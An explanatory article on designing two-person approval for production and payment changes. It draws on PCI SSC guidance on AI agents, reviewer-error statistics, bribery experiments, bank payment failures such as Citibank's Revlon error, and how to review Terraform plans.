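The word "individuals" in 6.2.3.1 is a problem when an agent is the author. Suppose Ravi tells an agent to change the payment program, reads the result and approves it. Ravi is an individual other than the originating author, so his review arguably fits the requirement's wording. But he both directed and reviewed the change, which the requirement is meant to prevent.

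PCI SSC's *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments*, which dates from 2025 according to PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), recommends that an AI system have its own credentials and that an individual person be responsible for its actions. Separate credentials make an agent easier to trace and disable, but they also weaken the audit check for two different names. If Ravi instructs an agent and then approves its change, the deployment record names the agent as author and Ravi as approver, so the check passes with only one person involved. Companies should record who instructed the agent and have someone else approve the change.

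The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) says AI systems shouldn't give management-level approvals because they can't accept responsibility. It also says AI shouldn't run the whole process from writing software to deploying it without a human involved. AI may provide input to an approval decision and act once a person has made it. These principles are guidance, except for the requirement that AI systems meet the council's existing standards. Similarly, PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) allows the assessors who check compliance to use AI to review documents and draft reports, but humans must validate the output and make the final decisions.

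A model could still count as an automated review under 6.2.3 or as an automated control under AS 2201, though the second is harder to defend. Auditors can rely on an old test of an automated control, such as a rule that blocks unmatched invoices, because such a control doesn't have lapses of attention and should behave as it did before if nobody has changed it. PCI SSC warns that AI output can vary for identical input and drift over time, so an AI reviewer may pass a change it rejected the day before. An auditor should therefore test an AI reviewer repeatedly, and again whenever the supplier updates the model.

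NIST is developing *overlays* that adapt its SP 800-53 controls to AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and set a February 2026 deadline for early comments on an outline for predictive AI. NIST also plans to cover groups of agents that act with limited human supervision. Unless NIST changes the wording of AC-3(2), its dual authorization control, an organisation that adopts the control needs two people to approve the actions it covers.

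PCI SSC allows a model to do most of the work. In its example, AI systems choose and install software patches, and a responsible human authorises this either system by system or with one blanket approval, depending on the risk. After a manager signs a blanket approval in January, an AI system could install hundreds of patches by December that no person has looked at. An auditor might accept that one signature as the documented approval for them all. The approval should therefore exclude any change that the team can't undo.

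## Choosing an approver whose check adds something

An approver who satisfies an auditor won't necessarily notice what the change's author overlooked. The approver can catch what the author missed only if the two overlook different things, which is hard to arrange even with careful people.

### Why two careful people miss the same fault

Suppose two engineers each miss one harmful change in 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only one in 400. But some faults are hard for everyone to see, so a harmful change that gets past one engineer is more likely than average to get past the other.

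Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this matters. They were at NASA, studying a way to make critical software more reliable: several programmers write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Their result also applies to people checking changes. Let *t*(*x*) be the chance that a checker picked at random misses fault *x*. Two such checkers both miss it with probability *t*(*x*)², and the average of this over all faults is

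E[*t*²] = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*)

Here E[*t*] is the average miss rate, and Var(*t*), the variance, measures how much the faults differ in difficulty. Independent checkers would both miss only E[*t*]² of the faults. The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to spot. Picking the two people separately and keeping them apart while they work doesn't remove the variance.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 faulty changes, 9,000 have an easy fault, which a checker misses 1 percent of the time, and the other 1,000 have a hard fault, which a checker misses half the time.

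| Faults remaining | Easy | Hard | Total | Total if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After one check | 90 | 500 | 590 | 590 |
| After two checks | 1 | 250 | 251 | 35 |
| After three checks | 0 | 125 | 125 | 2 |

One checker misses 5.9 percent of faults. If their misses were independent, two checkers would miss 0.35 percent, but they actually miss 2.5 percent, about seven times as much. The second check still catches more than half of the faults that the first one misses.

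Of the 590 faults that get past the first check, 500 are hard to catch, so the second checker misses 43 percent of the 590. The first check is often the author rereading her own work, so an approver who catches 94 percent of faults in general may miss almost half of those left in the changes that authors submit.

A specialist who misses 5 percent of the easy faults but only 10 percent of the hard ones could replace the second checker. Alone she misses 5.5 percent of all faults, hardly better than the person she replaced, but as a second check she leaves 55 faults instead of 251. If she missed just 1 percent of the hard faults, she would leave about 10. That is fewer than the 27 expected if the two checkers' misses were independent, because each checker is better than the other at one kind of fault.

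Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable. Under that assumption, getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five needed if programs failed independently. In later tests, separately written programs failed together, and language models make correlated errors too.

### Someone who knows different things

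Suppose Ravi wants to remove a column from the customer database because he searched the company's code and found nothing that uses it. He could ask Mei, who sits next to him. She knows the code well, so she'll probably run the same search and get the same answer. Owen, who prepares the finance reports, can't judge Ravi's database commands, but he knows that a spreadsheet outside the code reads that column every April.

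The company can ask Mei whether the command removes the right column and Owen whether anybody needs that column, since each is the better judge of that question. If it wants only one approver, it should choose Owen, because a rehearsal on a copy of the database would show whether Ravi had named the wrong column.

Like each member of an Air Force two-person team, the approver must be able to recognise a fault, so she needs to know the system that the change affects. This may be a different system from the one the author works on.

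A different source of information can help even when the two people have the same background. Mei could check the database's query log instead of searching the code. If the log goes back to last April, she would see the spreadsheet reading the column.

### Approving a change or making it twice

An approver usually sees the author's answer before she has one of her own, and it's easy to accept an answer that looks plausible. ISE-T avoids this by having two administrators make each change separately on copies of the machine. As Potter, Bellovin and Nieh explain in *Two-Person Control Administration* (2009), both copies start from the same read-only files, and a separate layer in each records whatever that administrator creates, alters or deletes. ISE-T then only has to compare the two layers. It ignores personal files, such as the history of typed commands, and checks that the other files have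 the same contents, owners and permissions. If they don't match, it shows both administrators the differences so that they can confer and try again, though one of them can then talk the other into a mistake.

The researchers asked nine experienced computer users to do eleven tasks each, and compared the results. They list eight tasks as producing equivalent changes, though they also describe users removing a program in two different ways and one user scheduling a daily job differently from the rest. Installing a remote-login service failed the comparison because each installation generates a random key. Editing a settings file also failed, because some users switched the service on for two network protocols and others for one, and some added a comment that made no practical difference.

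The eleventh task was the back door, which ISE-T caught every time. This was an easy test, since an honest partner wouldn't have added one. The researchers didn't measure how many honest mistakes duplication catches, or compare duplication with having a colleague approve the change.

Potter and colleagues accept that ISE-T is too expensive for many commercial sites. It also needs two available administrators and works poorly with databases, where identical operations can leave different timestamps. They propose two cheaper versions. In one, a senior administrator approves a junior's finished changes. In the other, a single administrator's changes go live immediately and an auditor later compares the log with the assigned task, which leaves the administrator time to use a back door before anyone reads the log.

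At $100 an hour, having a second engineer duplicate a two-hour job costs $200, compared with $25 for a fifteen-minute review. For a change with a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $5 million, duplication is worth the extra $175 if it raises the share of harmful changes caught by at least 7 percentage points.

The approver often needs to duplicate only the most important step. Before Ravi deletes customer accounts that nobody has used for five years, Mei can write her own query to find them without looking at his. If he finds 4,120 accounts and she finds 4,860, at least one of them has misunderstood something. The counts will still agree if both followed the same faulty instructions.

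### When the second person takes a share

A thief can turn an approver into an accomplice, and economists have tested in laboratories how easily this happens. They call the two-person rule by its European name, the *four-eyes principle*, and organisations such as the OECD recommend it against corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) describes a bribery game played by 192 people in Munich. A briber could send up to 12 units of money to an official, who received three times as much. An official who accepted could then pay 4 units to do the briber a favour worth 16, which cost the public 24. In most sessions this loss fell on other participants, and in the rest it reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

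Some officials decided alone, while others decided in pairs in which either member could block the deal. The members of a pair chose separately, then saw each other's choices and chose again if they disagreed. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages, and the deal failed if they did not reach agreement.

Officials who decided alone completed 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 percent when each member received the full bribe and 42 percent when they had to split it. If each member had independently been willing a quarter of the time, pairs would have completed only about 6 percent.

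The veto did little because the objectors usually gave way. With full bribes, the two officials at first disagreed about returning the favour in 32 percent of deals, and 73 percent of those disputed deals went through. With split bribes, they disagreed in 39 percent, and 53 percent of those went through. Of the 132 statements Schikora sorted from the pairs' messages, only 12 percent mentioned the harm to others, while 56 percent argued for tactics that would earn more money. Pairs also rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did, which gave bribers a reason to keep paying.

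In a student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether communication makes two officials' decisions less independent. Among 177 participants, individual officials accepted about half the bribes whether or not they could exchange messages. Without messages, both officials accepted 25 percent of the bribes, exactly the rate expected if they decided independently. After thirty seconds of chat, both accepted 41 percent, compared with an expected 27 percent. The chat hardly changed how willing each official was to accept a bribe, but it made the two much more likely to agree. The evidence is weaker than it looks because players earned snacks instead of money and the analysis counted repeated choices by the same people as separate observations.

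*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a two-person rule on the briber's side. Both bribers had to agree, and according to Horten they couldn't communicate. The rule made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Together these studies suggest that two strangers who can't talk are a better safeguard than two colleagues who can, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

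In Schikora's game, both officials profited from the bribe, neither could report the other, and they kept the same partner. A company can change all three conditions. In an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, reported in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026), bribery fell substantially when a monitor who might expose it was present. But in *Dealing with Opportunism* (Beck, 2021), pairs lied at least as much as individuals even when one member received separate pay for monitoring the other. Separate pay may not be enough if the monitor has nothing to gain from speaking up.

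### Deadlines, refusals and rotation

Approvers are more likely to share a deadline with the author than to be offered a bribe. If both have to finish a project by Friday, both have a motive to believe the change is safe. A better approver is someone who suffers if the change fails, such as the on-call engineer who would have to fix it. That engineer usually knows the system too, unlike the members of an outside board.

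The approver also needs the authority to refuse, and to be able to use it without suffering for it later. The objectors in Schikora's game had a complete veto and mostly gave it up. Checking can also make people unpopular. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could cheat for money, and a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent. They did so when the cheating didn't harm the leader. An approver who waves through a friend's risky change is in the same position as that leader.

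Companies can make checks routine so that nobody takes them as an accusation. A junior engineer shouldn't be the only approver for the head of her department. A manager who overrules a refusal should have to record the reason, and someone outside the project should read it.

Authors shouldn't choose their own approvers. Suppose each colleague has a one-in-two chance of missing a particular fault. A dishonest author who can ask five colleagues in turn and ignore refusals has about a 97 percent chance of getting an approval. The system should therefore assign the approver from a qualified group, and a refusal should stop the change until somebody resolves the objection.

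Rotating approvers, as NIST suggests, makes it harder for would-be accomplices to learn whom they can trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) studied a game in which two players could cheat the experimenter together but also betray each other. When players could see what everyone in their group had done before, they cooperated in cheating. When they had less information, they tended to betray each other. A company that lets all its engineers see who approves what, and how quickly, gives a thief similar information, though it also lets honest colleagues notice a careless approver.

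Andrighetto and colleagues also cite a KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters, 62 percent of whom had colluded. The colluders tended to be more senior and to have worked at the company longer than lone fraudsters. Without knowing how many honest employees fit that description, nobody can infer how risky long service is. Rotation also has a drawback if it replaces people who understand a system with people who don't. If only Ravi and Mei understand the payment program, the company should train a third person before it starts rotating.

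## What the approver must be shown: lessons from bank payments

Even an approver who knows the system and is free to refuse will approve a bad change if she can't see what is wrong with it. Banks have learned this by losing money, because their form of the two-person rule, *maker-checker*, covers payments they may never recover.

### How maker-checker works

Suppose a shop asks its bank to pay a kettle supplier £4,200. The payment goes through four steps:

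1. Entry: the maker types the supplier's account number and the amount into the payment system, which holds the payment as pending.
2. Verification: the checker, using her own login, compares the pending payment with the shop's instruction. If it's wrong she sends it back, because nobody would check a correction she made herself.
3. Release: somebody with the authority to do so lets the money go. For small payments this is often the checker, and for large ones a third person.
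4. Reconciliation: afterwards, somebody compares the bank's own books with a record from elsewhere, such as a statement from the bank that received the money.

At the verification step, some banks make the checker type the amount again without seeing the maker's figure. If the maker mistyped the amount and the checker types it correctly, the two entries won't match and the system will refuse the payment.

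The first three steps can prevent a loss, but reconciliation only detects one afterward, so its value depends on whether the bank can still reverse the payment.

### Citibank's Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022), a federal appeals court opinion that repeats most of the trial judge's findings nearly word for word, describes how Citibank sent those lenders far too much money.

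Five lenders were exchanging their share of the old loan for a share of a new one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest owed up to that day. The bank had to send out about $7.8 million. The principal, about $894 million, wasn't due for another three years.

The easiest, and perhaps only, way to record the exchange in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. Staff then directed the principal to an internal "wash account", so that the money never left the bank, and rebuilt the loan without the five lenders. Even a correct entry was therefore a full repayment, with an instruction to keep the principal in the bank. If staff got that instruction wrong, Flexcube would send the principal to the lenders.

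Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, which added an approver to the maker and the checker. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

The bank's manual told staff to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, according to BTW Media's account, which draws on the trial record. The maker filled in only PRINCIPAL. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the resulting screen as showing an internal account beside the word "PRINCIPAL", with an instruction to overwrite the default settlement. This would have reassured anyone who wanted the principal to stay in the bank.

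The checker had this entry and an email from the maker saying that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The approver had screenshots, and replied that the entry looked good and the principal was going to the wash account. Before the checker could finish, Flexcube displayed a warning that the account was a wire account and that funds would leave the bank. He expected the interest to leave, so he continued. The warning didn't show the total or where each part of the money was going.

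Shortly after 6 p.m. Citibank sent $893,944,008.52 of its own money to 315 lender accounts, along with the interest. At 6:53 the maker looked at a record that listed the principal as paid, and assumed the money had gone to the wash account. The checker noticed the error the next morning while reviewing the previous day's work, and raised the alarm at 9:37. Staff at first reported a technical fault, and Citibank didn't start asking for the money back until about 2:25 p.m.

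Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. In 2021 the trial judge ruled that they could keep it. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment.

### Why three people agreed

All three knew what was supposed to happen and thought that the PRINCIPAL field was enough to make it happen. This was the extreme case of the correlated misses that Eckhardt and Lee described, because a fourth person with the same screenshots and the same belief would have approved the payment too. They had checked that the screen showed the principal going to the wash account, but they needed to know how much money was about to leave the bank.

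The final warning couldn't help because, as BTW Media points out, it was equally true of the right payment and the wrong one. Suppose one such entry in 1,000 is a mistake. If a warning appears on all of them, an entry with the warning still has a one in 1,000 chance of being a mistake. If the warning appeared on 99 percent of the mistaken entries and only 1 percent of the correct ones, that chance would be about 9 percent, and a checker would have good reason to stop.

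Citibank had the information for such a warning:

| | What the staff intended | What the entry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Interest leaving the bank | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Principal leaving the bank | None | $893.9 million |
| Total leaving the bank | $7.8 million | $901.7 million |
| Money received from Revlon | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |

Nobody needs to understand Flexcube to see that the last two figures in the right-hand column don't match. Revlon also had to give written notice before repaying early, and it had given none. This was one of the facts that persuaded the Second Circuit that the lenders should have suspected a mistake, and Citibank was better placed than the lenders to know that no notice had been given.

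BTW Media argues that the software should have blocked any payment of principal that the borrower hadn't paid in, unless somebody gave a fresh approval that named the source of the money. That seems right, and better than an alarm for large payments, which would go off constantly at a bank where large payments are normal. But the argument relies on hindsight. The courts had to decide who owned the money, and made no finding about how Citibank should have designed its software.

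### $280 becomes $81 trillion

Citigroup, Citibank's parent, made a much larger error in April 2024, though no money left the bank. The previous month, a sanctions filter had blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in the system, so the bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of the Financial Times' report.

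A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the credit went through, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

Nobody has published what the second official saw, so we can't tell whether the screen was unclear or he didn't look. The third employee was working from the balances, which show the effect of a payment. An extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook there, since it was about 540 times Citigroup's stock market value.

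Citigroup replied that its "detective controls" had promptly found the error, and that its preventative controls "would have also stopped any funds leaving the bank". It told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that a payment of this size could not have gone out. This is believable because no bank has $81 trillion to send, but it means the protection came from the absurd size of the figure. If the screen had added only two zeros, $280 would have become $28,000, which is an ordinary payment.

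Also in the same month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth division pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount and nearly moved about $6 billion to a customer's account (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*, Bloomberg). The bank found the error on the next business day. According to an internal report that the Financial Times saw, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that this was unusual, but banks don't have to report near misses, so nobody can say how unusual it was.

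Citigroup has since automated the process behind the $81 trillion credit and set up a company-wide tool to vet large, unusual payments, according to Gillespie's sources. Both changes make sense because a program can compare every amount with the original instruction without fatigue.

### Punjab National Bank and the missing entries

Nobody suspects the Citibank staff of dishonesty, but prosecutors allege that insiders at Punjab National Bank, a state-run Indian bank, deliberately bypassed the checks by using one computer system and making no entries in another.

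Punjab National Bank sold *letters of undertaking*, guarantees that it would repay an Indian importer's loan from an overseas bank if the importer didn't. Judiciary UK's *GOI v. Nirav Modi judgment* (2022), an English court's ruling on an extradition request, sets out the proper procedure for issuing them. The importer applied with invoices and shipping documents. The branch head approved the letter if the importer had a large enough credit limit or put down 110 percent of the amount in cash. Staff then sent the guarantee over SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and at the same time entered it in the core banking system, which tracked what the bank might owe.

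The overseas banks paid out based on the SWIFT messages alone. Between February and May 2017, a branch in Mumbai issued 150 letters, worth about $1 billion, to three firms that the judge found were controlled by the jeweller Nirav Modi. Nobody entered the letters in the core system, and the judge thought the only reasonable explanation was an intention to mislead the bank. Investigators counted about 1,200 unrecorded letters going back to 2011. The firms used new loans to repay old ones, so for years the overseas banks were repaid and had no reason to complain.

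These findings are not a conviction, because the judge had to decide only whether the evidence justified a trial. Modi's lawyers argued that the bank had known about the arrangement all along and operated it openly. 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026) reports that a London court refused to reopen his appeal against extradition in March 2026.

There are two accounts of how the letters got past a second person. According to the court order *K.V. Brahmaji Rao* (2025), Indian prosecutors say that a deputy manager and a more junior colleague issued eight of them together. That would be collusion. The deputy manager reportedly told investigators that he had obtained a high-level SWIFT password without permission, which let him authorise letters, and had shared it with people at Modi's companies. If so, he needed no accomplice to authorise them.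 This second account comes from a press report of a suspect's questioning, Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018), so it is weaker evidence than the court order.

Somebody could have found the letters by comparing the SWIFT messages with the core system, but the bank found them by luck. The deputy manager retired in May 2017, and in January 2018 the firms asked his successors for more letters. When the bank told them to put up cash, the firms protested that they had never had to before. Staff looked for the earlier letters and found no entries for them. A policy of rotating staff would have exposed the letters years earlier.

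The Reserve Bank of India (2018) said it had confidentially warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016, and that it made its safeguards compulsory after the fraud at Punjab National Bank. Firstpost's *PNB scam* (2018) reported that investigators later accused senior Punjab National Bank executives of misleading the regulator on the subject in late 2016. According to Retail Banker International, the new rules gave banks until the end of April 2018 to link SWIFT to their core systems, and let them issue a guarantee only if it appeared in the core system.

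Linking the systems makes it much harder to send an unrecorded letter. But if one entry feeds both systems, they'll agree even when the entry is wrong. The bank still needs an outside record, most obviously a regular list from each overseas bank of the guarantees it holds.

### What to put in front of the approver

These cases suggest three rules for any approval:

1. Show the approver the effect of the change: the total, where it goes, and how it differs from normal.
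2. Have her work from the original instruction, and not from the author's description of it.
3. Afterwards, have somebody else compare the result with the instruction, using a record that neither the author nor the approver supplied.

The program that will carry out the change has to compute the effect shown to the approver, after applying all its defaults. A summary screen built on the assumption that the PRINCIPAL field was enough would have repeated Citibank's mistake. The inputs can stay available below the effect for anyone who needs to find out why it is wrong.

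Under the second rule, Citibank's checker would have written down "$7.8 million" from Revlon's payment before he read the maker's email. He could then have compared that figure with the total, if Flexcube had displayed one.

The third rule is more useful the sooner it is applied. Citigroup found the $81 trillion error from its balances in 90 minutes, while the money was still inside the bank. Citibank's staff found the Revlon error the next morning, after the money had left. Punjab National Bank took more than six years to find the first of its missing letters.

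### A price change

The same rules work for a production change. Suppose a shop's marketing team asks for 10 percent off its 38 kettles until Sunday. Ravi writes a command that cuts the price of every product with the category code KT, and Mei has to approve it. In this database KT stands for kitchen, but both of them think it stands for kettles.

If Mei sees only the command, she'll check that the discount is 10 percent and the category is KT, and approve it. The shop could show her this instead:

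| | Marketing's request | What the command will do |
|---|---|---|
| Products that change price | 38 | 2,140 |
| Most expensive product affected | A kettle at £89 | A fridge at £1,150 |
| Products in a typical price update | 20 to 60 | 2,140 |

Mei has to get the 38 from marketing's own message, because Ravi's ticket might contain only "10 percent off KT". She doesn't have to know what KT means.

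The figures are easy to produce. Most databases let an engineer run a command inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect only when somebody confirms it. She can count the altered rows and then cancel. A big transaction can block customers' orders while it is open, so it's safer to try the command on a recent copy of the data. Infrastructure tools can list what they are about to create or destroy.

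After the release, a script can load the shop's public pages as a customer would, compare every price with the day before, and send marketing the number that changed. It doesn't use the code KT, so it would report 2,140 even if the preview had been wrong. It would also catch an engineer who changed prices directly in the database. Mei's approval screen can't catch that change, the shop's equivalent of an unrecorded SWIFT message, because it never reaches her.

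The effect of new program code is harder to show. The approver sees a list of edited lines and has to work out for herself what they will do. For some programs, the team can run yesterday's 10,000 orders through both the old and the new code, with real payments switched off, and show her only the orders whose totals differ. If there are four, she can check each one properly. This won't reveal a fault that appears only in a Christmas sale, or a back door that behaves normally until its author uses it, so somebody still has to read the code.

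## Reviewing an infrastructure plan before it is applied

A change to servers, databases or networks can often come with a list of its effects, unlike a change to program code. Many teams describe this equipment in text files, a practice called *infrastructure as code*. A tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform then makes the real equipment match the files. Before it acts, Terraform can print an *infrastructure plan*, which lists the *resources* (single items such as a server, a database or a firewall rule) it will create, alter, replace or destroy.

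### How Terraform works out a plan

The files describe the infrastructure the team wants. Terraform also keeps a *state file*, its record of what it manages. If the shop's files contain a database entry named "customers", the state file links that entry to the ID of one real database in the cloud. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform needs this link to identify the real object an entry refers to.

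By default, planning takes three steps, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. Terraform reads the current settings of the real objects in its record, compares them with the files, and proposes actions that would remove the differences. The proposal depends on where a resource appears:

| In the files? | In the state file? | What Terraform proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create it, even if it already exists |
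| No | Yes | Destroy it |
| Yes, with different settings | Yes | Update it, or replace it if the cloud provider can't alter that setting |
| No | No | Nothing, even if it exists |

Deleting a few lines from a text file is therefore an instruction to destroy whatever they described.

### The marks and the gaps

Each entry in a plan starts with a mark:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+` | Create |
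| `~` | Update in place |
| `-` | Destroy |
| `-/+` | Destroy, then create a replacement |
| `+/-` | Create the replacement, then destroy the old one |

Spacelift, which sells software for running Terraform, advises readers to watch most carefully for `-/+`, which marks a resource that Terraform will destroy and recreate. Replacing a web server may do no harm, but a replacement database is normally empty. Terraform prints "forces replacement" beside the setting that causes the replacement.

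In an example from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a new secret value forces Terraform to replace one resource, and the plan ends "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Terraform counts the replacement as one addition and one destruction, so the same totals could describe creating one resource and destroying an unrelated one. The plan also hides the new value because the configuration files mark it as sensitive, so an approver can see that a setting will change but not what it will become.

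Terraform labels some values in a plan "known after apply". If a change creates a server and adds it to a load balancer, which shares visitors among servers, the cloud provider may not choose the server's address until the server exists. The approver then has to agree without seeing the address, as Cloud Posse's *Error: Values Cannot Be Determined Until Apply* points out. Terraform's design document on resource changes describes planning as predicting "the approximate effect" of a change. If the plan shows a definite value, the result must match it or Terraform reports an error, but an unknown value can become anything of the right type. Terraform can't produce a plan unless it knows how many resources it will create or destroy. If an unknown value matters, such as which machine a firewall rule will expose, the team can create the machine first and approve the rule separately.

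A plan can also contain changes its author didn't intend. Suppose the on-call engineer moves the shop's website to a larger server at 3 a.m. through the cloud provider's web page, without editing the files. Engineers call this *drift*. The next plan will include a move back to the small server, even if its author only wanted to edit a label. Since version 1.2, Terraform shows its note about changes made outside it only when the drift is related to a proposed change, according to *New Feature*, a support page from IBM, which owns Terraform's maker, HashiCorp. Terraform can't detect all drift, because some settings can be written but not read back. The option `-refresh=false` turns detection off.

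### Applying the plan that the approver read

Suppose Mei approves a plan at 2 p.m. and Ravi runs the apply command at 4 p.m. Unless he gives it a saved plan file, Terraform makes a new plan and prompts him to confirm it, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes. Mei hasn't seen this new plan, and with the `-auto-approve` option, Terraform applies it without prompting Ravi.

A plan reviewed at 2 p.m. can differ from one generated at 4 p.m. because a colleague released another change in between or somebody altered a resource by hand. Configuration files can also contain lookups whose results change. HashiCorp's example looks up the most recent version of Ubuntu, so a new release between the two plans could cause a label edit to replace the server.

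Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out only the actions in that file. It doesn't ask for confirmation, because it treats being given the file as approval, so the release system must make sure the file is the one the reviewer read. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends having only one plan waiting at a time, since applying one makes any others based on the same state out of date. Saved plans can contain passwords in plain text, so teams shouldn't attach them to tickets.

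Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. Each new version of the state file gets a higher serial number, and Terraform rejects a saved plan if its number doesn't match the latest one, according to a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum. This catches changes that a colleague applied with Terraform after the plan was saved. It doesn't catch edits made in the cloud provider's web console, because those don't change the state file until Terraform next runs. Teams should therefore apply plans soon after approval and let few people make changes by hand.

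### Forty labels and one database

Suppose the finance team wants a cost label, or *tag*, on 40 of the shop's resources. Ravi adds the tags and, in the same change, turns on encryption for the customer database, which a security audit had called for. Terraform can't encrypt an existing database on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, without replacing it. A user who added the same setting learned this in the forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. Ravi's plan ends with "1 to add, 40 to change, 1 to destroy".

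Mei is in a hurry, and the request is titled "Add cost tags". If each tag edit takes eight lines, she has 320 nearly identical lines to scroll through, with the database somewhere among them. If she divides two minutes evenly among the 41 entries, she spends about three seconds on the database. The totals don't look alarming either, because one addition and one destruction seem minor next to 40 changes.

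When the change goes live, the shop has an empty customer database. AWS normally deletes a database's automated backups along with it, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. If the files also configure AWS to skip the final copy, as the forum user's did, the shop needs a separately made copy to recover its data.

**A summary of destroys** would put the database in front of Mei. Terraform can export a plan in a format that programs can read, with a list of actions for each resource. A short script can print only the entries that include a deletion:

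> This plan will destroy and recreate the "customers" database to turn on encryption. The new database will be empty unless the plan restores a copy.

Mei still has to read this, but it is three sentences instead of 320 lines.

A policy rule doesn't depend on Mei's attention. The release system can refuse any plan that deletes a database until the database's owner separately approves the deletion. The rule has to check whether the list of actions includes "delete", because Terraform records a replacement as "delete" and "create" together, and a rule that matches only "delete" by itself will miss it. The rule also has to examine the actions, not just the planned end result. Ravi's plan replaces a full, unencrypted customer database with an empty, encrypted one, so it would pass a rule requiring encryption that the old database failed.

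**Deletion protection** works even if nobody has written a policy rule. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting rejects any plan to destroy the resource, and it saved the forum user's database. But according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, removing the database's whole entry from the files also removes the setting, and Terraform will then destroy the database. AWS's own protection blocks deletion whatever tool makes the request. AWS turns it on by default for databases created through its web page, so teams that create them with Terraform should check whether it is on. AWS blocks the deletion only when it starts, by which time some of the 40 tags may already be live.

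A ban on all replacements would go too far, because there are sometimes good reasons to replace a database. *Convert an unencrypted AWS RDS instance into an encrypted one* (2026), a procedure from the UK government's website team, describes one such case. Staff take the application offline, make an encrypted copy of the data, turn off deletion protection, and have Terraform recreate the database from the copy. The final plan is marked as a replacement, and, like Citibank's warning, that mark appears on both safe and unsafe changes. A safe plan has a line that names the copy to restore from, but an approver who doesn't know the procedure won't notice if that line is missing.

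### A reading order for the approver

An approver with limited time can read a plan in this order:

1. Before opening it, write down what the original request should change. For Ravi's request that is 40 tags, and nothing created or destroyed.
2. Check which environment and state file the plan uses, and that the release system will apply this saved plan.
3. Compare the totals with the expected numbers. A long list of new resources, where most should already exist, suggests a missing state file.
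4. Read every destroy and replacement, including the "forces replacement" line. For anything that holds data, find out where the copy is and whether anybody has restored from it.
5. Read updates to backups, deletion protection, permissions and network access.
6. Look for unknown values and drift that affect any of these.
7. Group the remaining edits by type and look for the odd one out.

This order is based on how plans go wrong, not on experiments. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well people or AI models spot dangerous plans. The nearest research covers infrastructure code. *GenSIaC* (2025) tested whether language models recognise security weaknesses in such code and found that they did much better after extra training on the task. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) had seven models write Terraform files, then tested the files with the plan command.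 For GPT-5.4, 73 percent of the files that passed a basic validity check also produced a plan. Most of the failures, 346 of 413, came from settings with no value. Ravi's files would have passed this test, because Terraform can plan the destruction of a database without an error.

### What a plan can't show

An update can delete data even when the plan shows nothing destroyed. For example, if an author changes the retention period for an AWS database's automated backups from 7 days to 0, the plan shows one update, but AWS deletes all the existing automated backups, according to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*. The change also causes an outage, according to AWS's *Backup retention period*. A summary of destroys would be blank, so the policy rule needs to cover this setting by name.

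An infrastructure plan covers only what its own files and state file describe, so it can leave out effects on other systems. For example, deleting a database on AWS turns any *read replicas* in the same region (live copies that other programs read from) into separate databases, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. These stop receiving updates, so if another team's reports use one, the reports will keep running on old data. The approvers therefore need to include someone who knows about those reports.

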